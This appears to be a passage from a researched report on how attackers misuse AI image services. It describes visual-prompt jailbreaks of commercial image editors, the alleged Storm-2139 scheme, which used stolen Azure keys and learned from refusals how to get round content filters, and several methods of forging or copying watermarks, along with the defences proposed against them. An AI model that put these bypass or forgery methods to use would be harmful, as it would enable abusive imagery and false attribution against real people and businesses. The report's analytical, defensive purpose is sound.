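Most of these results come from older, openly published models. Commercial image editors have improved a great deal since then, but two studies from 2026 show that their safeguards still check text more closely than pictures.

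Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, put forbidden requests inside the picture, as written words, arrows and circles, and left the text box empty. The requests got past the safeguards of four commercial image editors at high rates: 80.9% of the time for Google's Nano Banana Pro, about 70% for GPT Image 1.5, 97.5% for Qwen-Image-Edit and 94.1% for Seedream 4.5. But anyone can see these marks, so a shopper would not upload a picture of a coat with them on it by mistake. The method therefore suits a person who wants the forbidden image.

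Yang and colleagues tested image editors without an attack, giving them openly unsafe pictures with neutral requests. Gemini refused 24.2% of these requests and GPT Image 22.4%. When the request itself was harmful, the refusal rates were 87.1% and 81.6%. Sexual pictures were the main exception. Across harmful and harmless requests combined, Gemini carried out 24.4% of those involving unsafe sexual pictures and GPT Image 14.8%, compared with 65.2% and 60.4% for safe pictures from the same category.

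It is unclear how much this would help against an altered coat picture, which has no visible sexual content, because neither study tested invisible alterations. If the service's checker used an encoder like the attacker's, it might classify the coat as a nude and refuse it. A checker built on a different encoder would probably classify the picture as a coat and let it through, and the customer would then get an obscene image if the alteration worked on the generator. The tests with mismatched encoders suggest that a commercial editor with a secret encoder would be harder to hijack than IDM-VTON, though perhaps not safe. A small shop would have less protection because it is more likely to build its service on a published model.

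### Getting the picture to the customer intact

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues also assumed that the altered picture reached the service unchanged. They saved every picture as a PNG, a format that loses no information. Many websites compress or resize pictures, and a shopper may take a screenshot or crop out the background. Any of these could damage an alteration of a few colour levels.

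Chen and colleagues did not include compression in their comparison of defences because an attacker who expects it can prepare for it. They cite earlier work on alterations that survive compression, and their successes on two websites show that some alterations survive an ordinary upload. They did not measure how often an alteration survives when the attacker uploads a picture and a stranger downloads it and submits it to the service.

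They also assumed that people would come across the altered picture and choose it. A popular garment may have hundreds of copies online, and the attacker controls only some of them. Buying advertisements or running a website would help, but would also leave payment and account records that an investigator could follow. One shopper with a large following might be enough for an attacker who wants only to embarrass a shop.

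### Whom users blame

Chen and colleagues assume that users will blame the service. They define the innocent user as someone who will consider the service biased on seeing an obscene output from a picture that looks harmless. Their one real example is from February 2024, when Google stopped its image tool from producing pictures of people after it had made historically inaccurate ones. This shows that the public complains about biased image generators, but no outsider had altered anything, so the people who complained blamed the right company. It also doesn't show what someone would think after one strange result, especially if the next coat picture worked normally.

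Experiments on blame in other situations give the assumption some support. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average blame ratings were 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user. In a second study, where the user ordered the hacking, the averages were 47.4 for the system and 86.7 for the user. People seem to blame a user less for a harmless request, like the shopper's. When another version of the story included the system's developer, participants also saw the developer as a major cause and held the user less responsible.

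People may also blame the software rather than the company behind it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, participants were asked about a chatbot that hid its reasoning, and thirteen held the model responsible, eleven the company and two the user. Some also saw company disclaimers as an attempt to avoid blame. A shop that blames hackers when a customer complains might meet the same suspicion, even if it is telling the truth.

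Software cannot be a defendant, so a court has to assign any blame for it to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation. The shopper in the try-on example is both victim and user, so a jury could treat her more harshly, and the shop more gently, than Chen and colleagues expect the public to.

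These jurors had read an account of what each party did, but the shopper knows only what she uploaded and what came back. None of the studies put people in her position and asked whom they blamed, or asked again after explaining that an attacker had altered the picture. Their answers after the explanation would help a shop decide whether to investigate a complaint and publish what it finds. If people still blamed the shop, evidence of an attack might help it in court but do little for its reputation.

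## Stolen access keys and harmful images labelled as Microsoft's

An attacker who steals a business's access key can send requests that look like the business's own. Microsoft says this happened to several customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out models developed by OpenAI, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

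The details of the scheme come from Microsoft's side. According to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, Microsoft first sued under seal in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court unsealed the case the next month. Microsoft's own account, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. A judge can grant these provisional orders without deciding that the allegations are true. The amended complaint of February 2025 names four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

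### How the scheme worked

Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for money, and users, who made the images. It alleges that a user's request took this route:

1. The user typed a description of an image into a program that the group supplied.
2. The program sent the request to a proxy, a computer that relays traffic so that the two ends never communicate directly.
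3. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key, in the same form as a customer's genuine request.
4. If Azure's filters allowed the request, DALL-E made the image.
5. The proxy saved a copy of the image on an Amazon cloud computer, recorded the request in its own log and sent the result to the user.

A stolen key gave users access to Azure, but Azure also checks requests and images for prohibited content and rewrites some requests to make them safer. Microsoft alleges that the group's program tried to prevent the rewriting and reported each refusal, which helped the group learn how to get round the filters. The scheme therefore combined theft with a jailbreak. Requests came from the account whose key had been stolen, although the users' wording determined what the images showed. Of the seven unnamed users in the amended complaint, three do not appear to have made anything that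 broke Microsoft's rules.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. It dates the fraudulent traffic from 26 July to at least 17 September, and says the scheme would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. The group may have kept going for those seven weeks by using keys from several customers and switching to another whenever one stopped working.

Busy customers may not have noticed a few dozen extra images a day. Microsoft claims damages for at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its protections, an average of about 46 a day over those 54 days, divided among several companies. The real number may be much higher.

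### A customer's account and Microsoft's name

The images and Azure's records pointed to different companies. Azure had attached Content Credentials to each image that named the Azure OpenAI Service as the technology that made it, in a field containing Microsoft's registered trademark. Azure's records, however, listed each request under the customer whose key was used. If the shop in the try-on example had been one of those customers, nothing in the image's credentials would have identified it, and Microsoft's staff would have traced the request to the shop's account without learning who had used the key.

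Both records were accurate and neither was forged, since Azure made the image and the request carried the shop's key. But it would be wrong to conclude from them that Microsoft approved of the image or that the shop asked for it.

Microsoft also alleges that the group's system could replace the original metadata with its own. An image altered this way would no longer carry Microsoft's name, although Azure had made it. The complaint does not include the number of images altered, so it is unclear how many reached the public with Microsoft's name still attached.

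### The trademark claim

Microsoft relies on the surviving labels to claim false designation of origin under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. It alleges that the defendants generated or distributed images with its name in the metadata, and that this is likely to mislead people into thinking Microsoft was connected with the defendants or had sponsored or approved their actions. It also alleges that the images harm its reputation and tarnish a famous trademark.

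Because the label was true, Microsoft's argument depends on what people infer from it, and the defendants could say that the inference is unreasonable. A photograph's metadata often includes the name of the camera's maker, and few people conclude that the maker approved of the picture. Most viewers never open an image's metadata. The complaint alleges that confusion is likely but gives no example of anyone who was misled.

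The defendants could also point out that Microsoft's own software put its name on the images. Microsoft's code of conduct forbids customers to use its AI services to remove or alter Content Credentials, so a customer who used the service to remove the label and avoid a possible trademark claim would break the code. Microsoft's best answer is probably that the defendants had no right to make or distribute the images, so they cannot complain that keeping the label and removing it both carried risks.

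Microsoft has made a similar claim about software. The legal blog internetcases describes a lawsuit against four unnamed defendants over code-signing certificates, which computers use to check whether they can trust a program. Microsoft alleged that two of the defendants created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get certificates, which they sold to criminals who used them to disguise malware. In that case too, a genuine Microsoft credential ended up on something Microsoft had not approved. But the argument about confusion is stronger for software, because a code-signing certificate is meant to show that a program can be trusted, while Content Credentials only record how an image was made.

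Even if the claim succeeded, it would not help a viewer who finds Microsoft's name in an offensive image, because Azure attaches the same kind of label whether the request comes from a paying customer or a thief. Somebody has to look at the account behind the request to tell the two apart.

### What Azure's records could show

According to the complaint, Azure stores all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's help site, gives the same period. Azure keeps the material separately for each resource, meaning each installation of the service that a customer has set up. Microsoft's reviewers can read it only after the monitoring system has flagged it. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain unless the abuse is severe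 or recurring.

Microsoft's records could help the shop a good deal. They would show a run of requests for sexual images of celebrities, which would look nothing like the work of a fitting service. The shop could also compare the records with its own log. A thief's requests go straight to Azure without passing through the shop's software, so they would appear only in Microsoft's records. But this comparison is not conclusive, because a dishonest shop could create the same mismatch by deleting log entries or using the key from another computer.

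The records could not identify the user as easily, because the proxy stood between the user and Azure, and tracing the connection would lead only to the proxy. The proxy's log might be more useful, because Microsoft alleges that it recorded users' prompts. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one proxy with more than 3,500 users. That figure is unconfirmed, but it gives an idea of how many people might be using a few customers' keys.

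Microsoft, unlike any single customer, can also see when one proxy sends requests with the keys of several unrelated companies. Theft is then a more likely explanation than misconduct by all of them at once, but it is not the only one. The same email includes an accusation that proxy operators stole keys and falsely claimed they were donated. A customer that really had donated its key would have broken its contract, but requests made with that key would arrive through the same proxy and look much like those made with a stolen one.

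Under the 30-day limit, material from 17 September, the last known day of the traffic, would have expired by about 17 October unless Microsoft had saved a copy for its investigation. Microsoft sued two months later. A shop that learned of the theft from a monthly bill might have only days left to ask for records of the earliest requests.

Some customers have no such material because Microsoft lets approved customers turn the storage off, mainly because they handle confidential data. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, customers cannot do this themselves and typically need to be large accounts with their own Microsoft representatives. A small shop's requests are therefore more likely to be on file than a bank's. If a bank has turned storage off to protect its clients' privacy and someone steals its key, there will be no stored prompts that might show a stranger wrote them.

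By 2026, Microsoft's privacy page no longer stated that Azure keeps everything for 30 days. Automated tools, including AI models, now review suspicious activity first, without storing the prompts or outputs. Azure may store a sample for human reviewers, still filed by customer resource. The change is better for privacy, but a customer accused of making a particular image may find that nobody kept the request for it.

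In Microsoft's account, the logs played little part in identifying the people behind the scheme. Microsoft reports that the first court filing helped it gather more information, and that the seizure and the unsealing set members of the group against one another. Some speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and one post linked to what appeared to be a member's LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. People who might be defendants have a reason to accuse someone else, so these tips need independent support.

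### Is the customer responsible for a thief's images?

To use Azure, a business must accept Microsoft's customer agreement, which makes the business responsible for "any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. A copy of Microsoft's agreement on the British government's contracts website has the same sentence, so the wording appears to be standard.

Taken alone, those words cover a thief's use, because the thief used the customer's account to make images that broke Microsoft's rules. But the clause is headed "End Users", and the sentence begins by requiring the customer to control its end users' access. The shop could argue that it accepted responsibility only for people it let in, such as its staff and shoppers. Microsoft could reply that the second half of the sentence covers "any use", not just use by end users.

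Microsoft has not made that argument in this case. It describes the customers as victims, seeks nothing from them, and accuses the defendants of draining the customers' accounts and interfering with their contracts. It would be awkward for Microsoft to also hold the customers responsible for the images. But its position in this lawsuit would not necessarily prevent it from relying on the clause against another customer. Microsoft also does not say in the complaint whether it refunded the customers for the thieves' use.

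An older contract, Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement of March 2019, deals with stolen credentials more directly. The customer is responsible for keeping them confidential and must promptly report any possible misuse. It must also defend Microsoft against outsiders' claims that arise from a violation of the company's acceptable use policy, though the agreement does not specify whose violation counts. If a celebrity sued Microsoft over an image made with the shop's key, Microsoft might ask the shop to take over the defence and pay any damages. The agreement generally caps each side's liability at about a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to this duty, so a small customer could face a very large bill. The shop would answer that a thief who never accepted the policy cannot violate it on the shop's behalf.

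How the key got out also matters, because a shop that published its key in code is easier to criticise than one whose well-guarded computers were broken into. Microsoft has said publicly that the group took exposed credentials from public sources, which suggests that some customers had been careless. In its complaint, Microsoft is more cautious. It says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, and notes that thieves can also take keys from secure systems during a data breach.

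Microsoft's choices may also affect liability. According to the complaint, a key is the default way to log in to most Azure services, but Microsoft advises customers running live services to switch to another login system or to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. A customer that kept the default could ask why Microsoft made the less secure method the default, and Microsoft would say that it gave a clear warning.

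These clauses do not bind the people in the images, who did not sign the agreement and can sue Microsoft, the customer or both. They are not parties to the Storm-2139 case, in which Microsoft seeks damages for its own losses.

### The outcome so far

The case does not seem to have reached a final judgment. *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page on the lawsuit from the legal news service Law360, mentions the website seizure but no ruling on whether the defendants are liable. Microsoft dropped its claims against one person in Illinois to avoid complicating possible criminal proceedings, but kept the right to bring them again. It also publicly mentioned a suspect in Florida and said it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

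If the defendants never appear, the case may end without anyone challenging Microsoft's trademark argument on the ground that an accurate label cannot be a false designation of origin. In an earlier Microsoft lawsuit against two unnamed defendants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction (*Order*, 2021). A court grants a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, and it generally accepts the claimant's factual allegations. A similar result here would give Microsoft an enforceable order.

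### Newer thefts

Stealing access to AI models has since become a business. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report from its threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant, describes a series of such thefts. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it. The person who stole a key, the person who sold access to it and the person who wrote the request may therefore be three different people who don't know each other.

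*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a resale service that offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while passing almost $1 million in costs to a single company. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Such a spike is good evidence for the victim, because few businesses suddenly increase their use this much. Generating the images in the Storm-2139 case may not have caused a spike, and the images could do serious harm even if they cost very little to make.

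Other tactics leave records that look worse for the victim. In several incidents that Sugue describes, the attackers switched on an AI service that the company had never used. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the bill rise. The cloud provider's records would show the company's own systems setting up a new service and creating accounts to use it. An investigator would have to find the earlier break-in to see that an attacker was responsible.

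A stolen key can also make its owner look like an attacker. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, an article by a security consultant (Heaton, 2026), describes how Amazon used decoy servers to watch criminals' AI agents in October and November 2026. In the largest campaign, the agents ran on stolen keys while they searched for more. If one of those keys had belonged to the shop, the AI supplier's records would have linked the shop to thefts from other companies.

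Heaton also reports an experiment at Stony Brook University, in which researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages on public websites. A bot tested one Amazon key within eight seconds. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, then someone spent the whole balance in less than a day, perhaps after buying them from whoever had found them. Such a delay may make it hard for a business to work out which leak led to the misuse. Every AI key that was drained had unrestricted permissions. A business that limited what its keys could do would therefore have been less attractive to thieves in this test, and it could cite those limits as evidence that it had taken care.

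## Forged watermarks and the rules on marking AI output

Microsoft's name on the Storm-2139 images was accurate because its service had made them, but a forged watermark attributes an image to a company whose service didn't make it. If a forger added the shop's watermark to a nude image made with other software, anyone who checked the image with the shop's own detector would seem to have proof that the shop was responsible. The shop's log would contain no matching request, but the public might suspect the shop of deleting the record.

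The forger's method depends on how the service adds the watermark. Many services slightly change the pixels of the finished picture. Others write the watermark into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts.

### How a watermark gets into the noise

Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly published image generator, starts each picture from 16,384 random numbers. They come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative, and each one has two parts:

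number = sign × size

The watermark uses only the signs. A secret key turns a short message, such as a serial number, into a pattern of 16,384 pluses and minuses that looks random to anyone without the key. The sizes stay random. Generation then goes ahead as usual, and because the marked noise looks like ordinary noise, the pictures are no worse. (Researchers call such a watermark "undetectable", meaning that only someone with the key can detect it.)

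The deployer reads the watermark by running generation in reverse. A diffusion model can remove noise in steps that involve no further randomness, so software can work back from a finished picture to an estimate of its starting noise without knowing the prompt. The estimate contains errors, especially if someone has compressed or resized the picture, but the pattern is redundant enough to correct many of them. If the corrected signs fit the key, the detector reports a watermark.

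### Two forgeries from one picture

Running generation in reverse requires no key. An attacker with a similar model can recover the noise from any marked picture, signs included, and use it again. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tested two ways of doing this, both taken from earlier work by Müller and colleagues:

- In reprompting, the attacker generates a new picture from the recovered noise with a different prompt. The attacker might order one ordinary coat picture from the shop, recover its noise, and generate a nude from it.
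- In imprinting, the attacker takes a real photograph and makes small changes to it until running generation in reverse leads to the recovered noise. The photograph looks much the same but now carries the watermark.

Imprinting a watermark on a real photograph can also discredit it. A politician caught on camera could point to the watermark as evidence that AI generated the picture.

Without further protection, detectors for two noise watermarks accepted 92.2% to 96.9% of reprompted pictures and at least 98% of imprinted ones when the attacker had the deployer's own model. When the attacker used an older model instead, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack still succeeded with 69.2% to 86.6% of reprompted pictures, so keeping the model secret is only a partial defence.

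### Copying a watermark from finished pictures

Watermarks in the pixels require a different attack. For *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) collected 5,000 watermarked pictures from a service and trained a diffusion model on them. All the pictures carried the same watermark, so the model learned it as part of what pictures look like. To forge the watermark, the attacker takes an unmarked picture two-fifths of the way to noise, which removes fine detail but keeps the content. The model then restores the detail and adds the watermark in the process. A final adjustment reduces visible flaws.

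On four published watermarking methods, detectors accepted an average of 97.4% of the forgeries. That figure overstates the attack's success, because the detectors' threshold was loose enough to accept 5% of clean pictures as well. The test on Amazon's Titan image generator is more persuasive, since Amazon had set the threshold itself. Dong and colleagues, who did not know how Amazon's watermark worked, submitted 100 forgeries from each of four picture collections to Amazon's public detector. It accepted all of them from three collections and 99 from the fourth, usually with its highest level of confidence. The attack needed 5,000 pictures, which would cost about $200 at the price Dong and colleagues mention, about $800 for 20,000.

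Amazon updated its system on 28 March 2025 and said the change made detection more robust without reducing its accuracy. Dong and colleagues worked with Amazon on the fix but do not report the attack's success rate after the update, so it is unclear how much harder forgery became.

The same attack failed against Tree-Ring, an early watermark in the noise. The detector accepted 3% to 6% of the forgeries, about the false-positive rate its threshold would allow for unmarked pictures. But Tree-Ring uses a fixed pattern, and other attackers have copied it by averaging many marked pictures. The watermarks that Wang and colleagues tested prevent this by using a new pattern for every picture. However, an attacker can copy them from a single picture by running generation in reverse.

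An attacker can also copy a watermark in the pixels from a single marked picture. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, trained a model to score natural photographs higher than the same photographs with artificial waves, lines or noise added. They then adjusted a marked picture to raise its score. They took what this removed as an estimate of the watermark and added it to another picture.

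Souček and colleagues measured what percentage of the hidden message's bits the detector read correctly from the forgery, where guessing would give 50%. It read 100% correctly for a method called CIN, 83% for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark. MBRS hides 256 bits, so 83% is far more than chance could produce, and a detector that checks only whether a watermark is present would probably accept the forgery. If the bits recorded which customer made the picture, the errors might garble the name. TrustMark was hard to forge, possibly because both its watermark and its detector depend heavily on the picture. The researchers recommend training detectors to reject a watermark that comes from a different picture.

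Text watermarks have the same problem. A common kind uses a key to favour certain words at each step, and the detector counts how many favoured words a text contains. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested an attack that works out the favoured words by querying the model. Detectors accepted 98% to 100% of the resulting forgeries, but only 47% to 64% both passed and met a standard for text quality. The attack needs the model's word probabilities, which a service can withhold.

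### Choosing keys at random

An attack that learns from many samples works best when all of them carry the same watermark. Dong and colleagues chose each picture's hidden message at random from a pool of 100, which lowered the attack's success rate to between 72.7% and 77.5%. But an attacker who collected 20,000 pictures instead of 5,000 could raise it back above 90%.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adds a stricter rule. The deployer picks one of several keys at random to watermark each output. The detector tries them all and accepts the output only if it finds a watermark with exactly one key. An attacker who trains on these outputs learns a mixture of watermarks, and a strong copy of that mixture matches several keys at once, so the detector rejects it.

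Suppose there are r keys, and each has the same chance p of detecting a watermark in the forgery, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one does is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1)

This is largest when p is 1/r. With four keys it can't exceed 42%, however many samples the attacker collects. The limit applies only if the keys respond independently and the attacker cannot sort the samples by key.

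In tests with four keys, the rule did better than this limit. The success rate for forging harmful text fell from 64–87% to 15–26% for one kind of attack, and from 74–82% to 1–6% for another, in which the attacker trained a model to imitate the outputs. In a small test with Tree-Ring pictures, the forgery success rate fell from 100% to 2% when the attacker had at least 200 pictures. The detector missed at most 3% of genuine outputs.

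The defence is much weaker against an attacker who sorts the samples. An attacker who had examples labelled by key succeeded up to 65% of the time. An attacker without labels who grouped similar texts together reached 62% against one text watermark and 45% against another.

When two keys detect a watermark, the deployer also learns that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary detector would report no watermark. But an innocent person can cause the same result by pasting together two genuine answers, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reviewing such cases before accusing anyone.

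Random keys do little against reprompting or imprinting. A single picture carries a single key, and the forgery copies it exactly.

### Checking the watermark against the picture

To address this gap, Wang and colleagues, who tested both kinds of forgery, designed a system called Tripwire-WM. It stores a summary of the picture's meaning in the sizes of the starting numbers, which the watermark leaves unused. A forger who reuses the noise also copies the summary of the old picture, and the detector can see that it doesn't fit the new one. Generation takes six steps:

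1. The system gives the picture a serial number that it never uses again, and the watermark writes this number into the signs.
2. From the serial number and a secret key, the system produces a set of reference sizes and a string of random bits.
3. The model makes a draft picture from the signs and the reference sizes.
4. A separate network summarises the draft in 128 bits. Its developers train it to give similar summaries to pictures from the same prompt and different summaries to pictures from different prompts.
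5. An error-correcting code stretches the summary to 16,384 bits, one for each starting number, and the system scrambles them with the random bits.
6. Where the bit is 0, the system keeps the reference size. Where it is 1, the system swaps a small size for a large one or the reverse. The model then generates the final picture.

The draft is necessary because the summary has to go into the noise before the final picture exists. The swap in the last step follows a simple rule:

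new size = F⁻¹(1 − F(old size))

Here F is the share of random sizes smaller than a given one. A size of 0.13, which is larger than 10% of the others, becomes 1.64, which is larger than 90%. Because small and large sizes swap evenly, the whole set still looks random, and no one without the key can see the watermark.

To check a picture, the detector recovers the starting noise and reads the signs. If it finds no serial number, it labels the picture "unwatermarked". Otherwise, it uses the serial number and the key to rebuild the reference sizes, reads the stored summary, and compares it with a new summary of the picture. If the two summaries match, it labels the picture "watermarked". If they don't, it labels the picture "forged", and the deployer receives an alert.

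Sometimes the stored summary is unreadable because heavy editing has damaged the picture or a forger has replaced the sizes. The detector then checks whether the recovered sizes are still related to the reference sizes. If they are, it labels the picture "unverified" and rejects it without an alert. Otherwise, it labels the picture "forged".

Wang and colleagues compared Tripwire-WM with SemBind, an earlier defence that ties the signs to the picture's meaning. SemBind rejects a forgery by finding no watermark in it, so the deployer never learns of the attempt. The table shows the share of forgeries each defence accepted when the attacker had the deployer's own model. The everyday captions come from the MS-COCO collection, and the artistic prompts come from Stable Diffusion users.

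| Prompts and underlying watermark | Reprompted, SemBind | Reprompted, Tripwire-WM | Imprinted, SemBind | Imprinted, Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday captions, PRC | 16.9% | 1.4% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday captions, Gaussian Shading++ | 46.2% | 1.8% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Artistic prompts, PRC | 38.2% | 13.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Artistic prompts, Gaussian Shading++ | 61.4% | 11.3% | 43.0% | 0.0% |

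Tripwire-WM did better in every comparison, though its designers ran the tests. Each figure for imprinting comes from only 100 attempts, so a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of 2% or 3%. Tripwire-WM also raised an alert for 78.3% to 94.3% of the reprompted pictures and all of the imprinted ones. It accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures, and at least 85.5% of those that had been compressed, blurred or similarly processed. Making a picture took six seconds instead of three.

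The results were worse for artistic prompts because the summarising network was trained on captions that were more like the everyday prompts. Forgeries also succeeded more often when they resembled the picture they came from. Among artistic prompts, the success rate rose from 4% for the least similar pairs to about 25% for the most similar. The network can tell a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. This matters for a fitting service, where every picture shows a person in a garment. A nude would probably have a different summary from a picture of someone in a coat, but a forger might be able to replace one customer with another.

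The defence also depends on the attacker not having the key or the summarising network, not knowing which public models the network is built on, and not being able to submit pictures to the detector. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker who knew which three public models the network used could get 60.2% of forgeries accepted, and an attacker who had the network itself could get 82.6% accepted. An extra check stopped both attacks, but the researchers did not test it against an attacker who had prepared for it.

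Because the detector needs these secrets, only the deployer or a service it trusts can run it. A dishonest deployer could therefore report that a genuine picture was forged, and nobody else could check. Giving the secrets to an independent body would make the verdict more believable. When the verdict is "forged", the serial number identifies the genuine picture that the forger copied, and the deployer's log might show who ordered that picture. That customer may be innocent, because the forger could have taken the picture from their social media page.

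### What a detection proves

PRC and Gaussian Shading++ falsely detect a watermark in at most one in a million unmarked pictures. The chance that an attribution is wrong can be higher, because it also depends on how many unmarked pictures and how many forgeries people check.

Suppose people check a billion pictures. A deployer made one million of them, forgers made 10,000 by reprompting, and the other 998,990,000 are unrelated to the deployer. At a false positive rate of one in a million, about 999 of the unrelated pictures would appear to carry the deployer's watermark. The table also includes the acceptance rates that Wang and colleagues measured for everyday captions with the PRC watermark.

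| | PRC alone | With SemBind | With Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures accepted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 996,000 |
| Unmarked pictures accepted by chance | 999 | 999 | up to 999 |
| Forgeries accepted | 9,560 | 1,690 | 140 |
| Wrong attributions | 10,559 | 2,689 | up to 1,139 |
| Share of all attributions that are wrong | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

With PRC alone, forgeries cause about nine-tenths of the errors, and just over 1,000 forgeries would cause as many errors as chance does. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor measure of how reliable an attribution is once people start forging the watermark.

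A 1% error rate may seem acceptable, but complaints do not concern a random sample of pictures. Suppose one in 1,000 of both the genuine pictures and the chance detections is obscene, while every forgery is obscene. With PRC alone, the obscene pictures that appear to carry the deployer's watermark would include about 1,000 that the deployer made and 9,561 that it did not, so the attribution would be wrong for 91% of them. With SemBind it would be wrong for 63%, and with Tripwire-WM for about 12%. These percentages depend on an invented number of forgeries, and nobody knows the real one. But a court considering an obscene picture should take into account how often forgers target such pictures, as well as how often the detector errs on ordinary ones.

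An alert from Tripwire-WM would not be enough to clear a deployer either. The detector flagged 0.4% of genuine pictures and 94.3% of forgeries as forged. At those rates, it would flag 4,000 of the million genuine pictures and 9,430 of the 10,000 forgeries, so about 30% of its alerts would be false.

### Content Credentials

Forging Content Credentials is much harder because they rely on digital signatures. A credential contains statements about the file, such as that an AI system made it, and a checksum of the file's contents, called a hash. The company whose software made or edited the file, rather than the user who typed the prompt, normally signs the statements and the hash with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.

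The hash no longer matches if someone alters the picture, and the signature fails if they alter the statements. To put a false credential on a picture, an attacker would have to steal the private key or get the company's software to sign the wrong file. The attacker could instead sign the picture under another name, but a viewer who checks the certificate will see that it isn't the shop's.

A valid signature on a file shows who vouched for its statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but the statements may still be false.

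Removing a credential is easy. As Wang and colleagues note, the signed metadata disappears when software re-encodes the file, which many websites do automatically. This limits how much credentials can help a deployer. Even if the shop signs every picture it makes, a missing credential doesn't prove that an obscene picture came from somewhere else, because someone could have removed the credential.

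A watermark survives ordinary processing better than a signature does, but it is easier to forge. Using both helps, but a picture with the shop's watermark and no signature could be a genuine picture that lost its signed metadata or a forgery that never had any.

### What the marking laws require

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as AI-made. The European Commission says the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 50, deployers must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the marking duty may apply later to systems that were already on the market, because the Commission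 had proposed giving them until 2 February 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, fills in the details. Joining is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, while others must prove that their own methods are adequate.

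According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the code calls for two kinds of mark: metadata that the provider signs and dates, and an invisible watermark. Keeping logs or fingerprints of outputs is optional. IPTC believes that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, currently fits the description of the signed metadata. When their systems transform a file, signatories must, as far as feasible, avoid deliberately removing existing metadata marks. Their terms must also forbid users to strip the metadata. Signatories must provide a free way to check whether content came from their system, and by 2 February 2027 they must make these detectors work together so that people do not have to try each company's separately. According to the law firm Philip Lee, signatories also must not sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks.

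California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, has also applied since 2 August 2026. It covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users, so it would bind a large developer but not a small company that rents a model. The company must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free public detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance information they find and must not knowingly strip it. A duty on camera makers takes effect in 2028.

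None of these rules expressly requires a watermark that resists forgery. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a watermark's robustness, its ability to survive alteration, from its security, which includes resistance to forgery. The AI Act's list of requirements includes "robust" but does not mention security. California's Act also addresses survival, requiring the hidden disclosure to be extremely difficult to remove, to the extent feasible.

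The code comes closest to requiring that marks resist forgery. It does require this of signed metadata, which must reveal tampering. Whether watermarks must also resist forgery depends on how regulators read the general terms "reliable" and "robust". The law firm PLMJ summarises "reliable" as correctly identifying AI-made content with low error rates, and "robust" as keeping up that performance despite screenshots, resizing, "copying or modification" and attempts to hide where content came from. A regulator could read "copying" to include copying a watermark onto another picture. But the word more naturally means copying the picture itself, since the rest of the list concerns damage and concealment.

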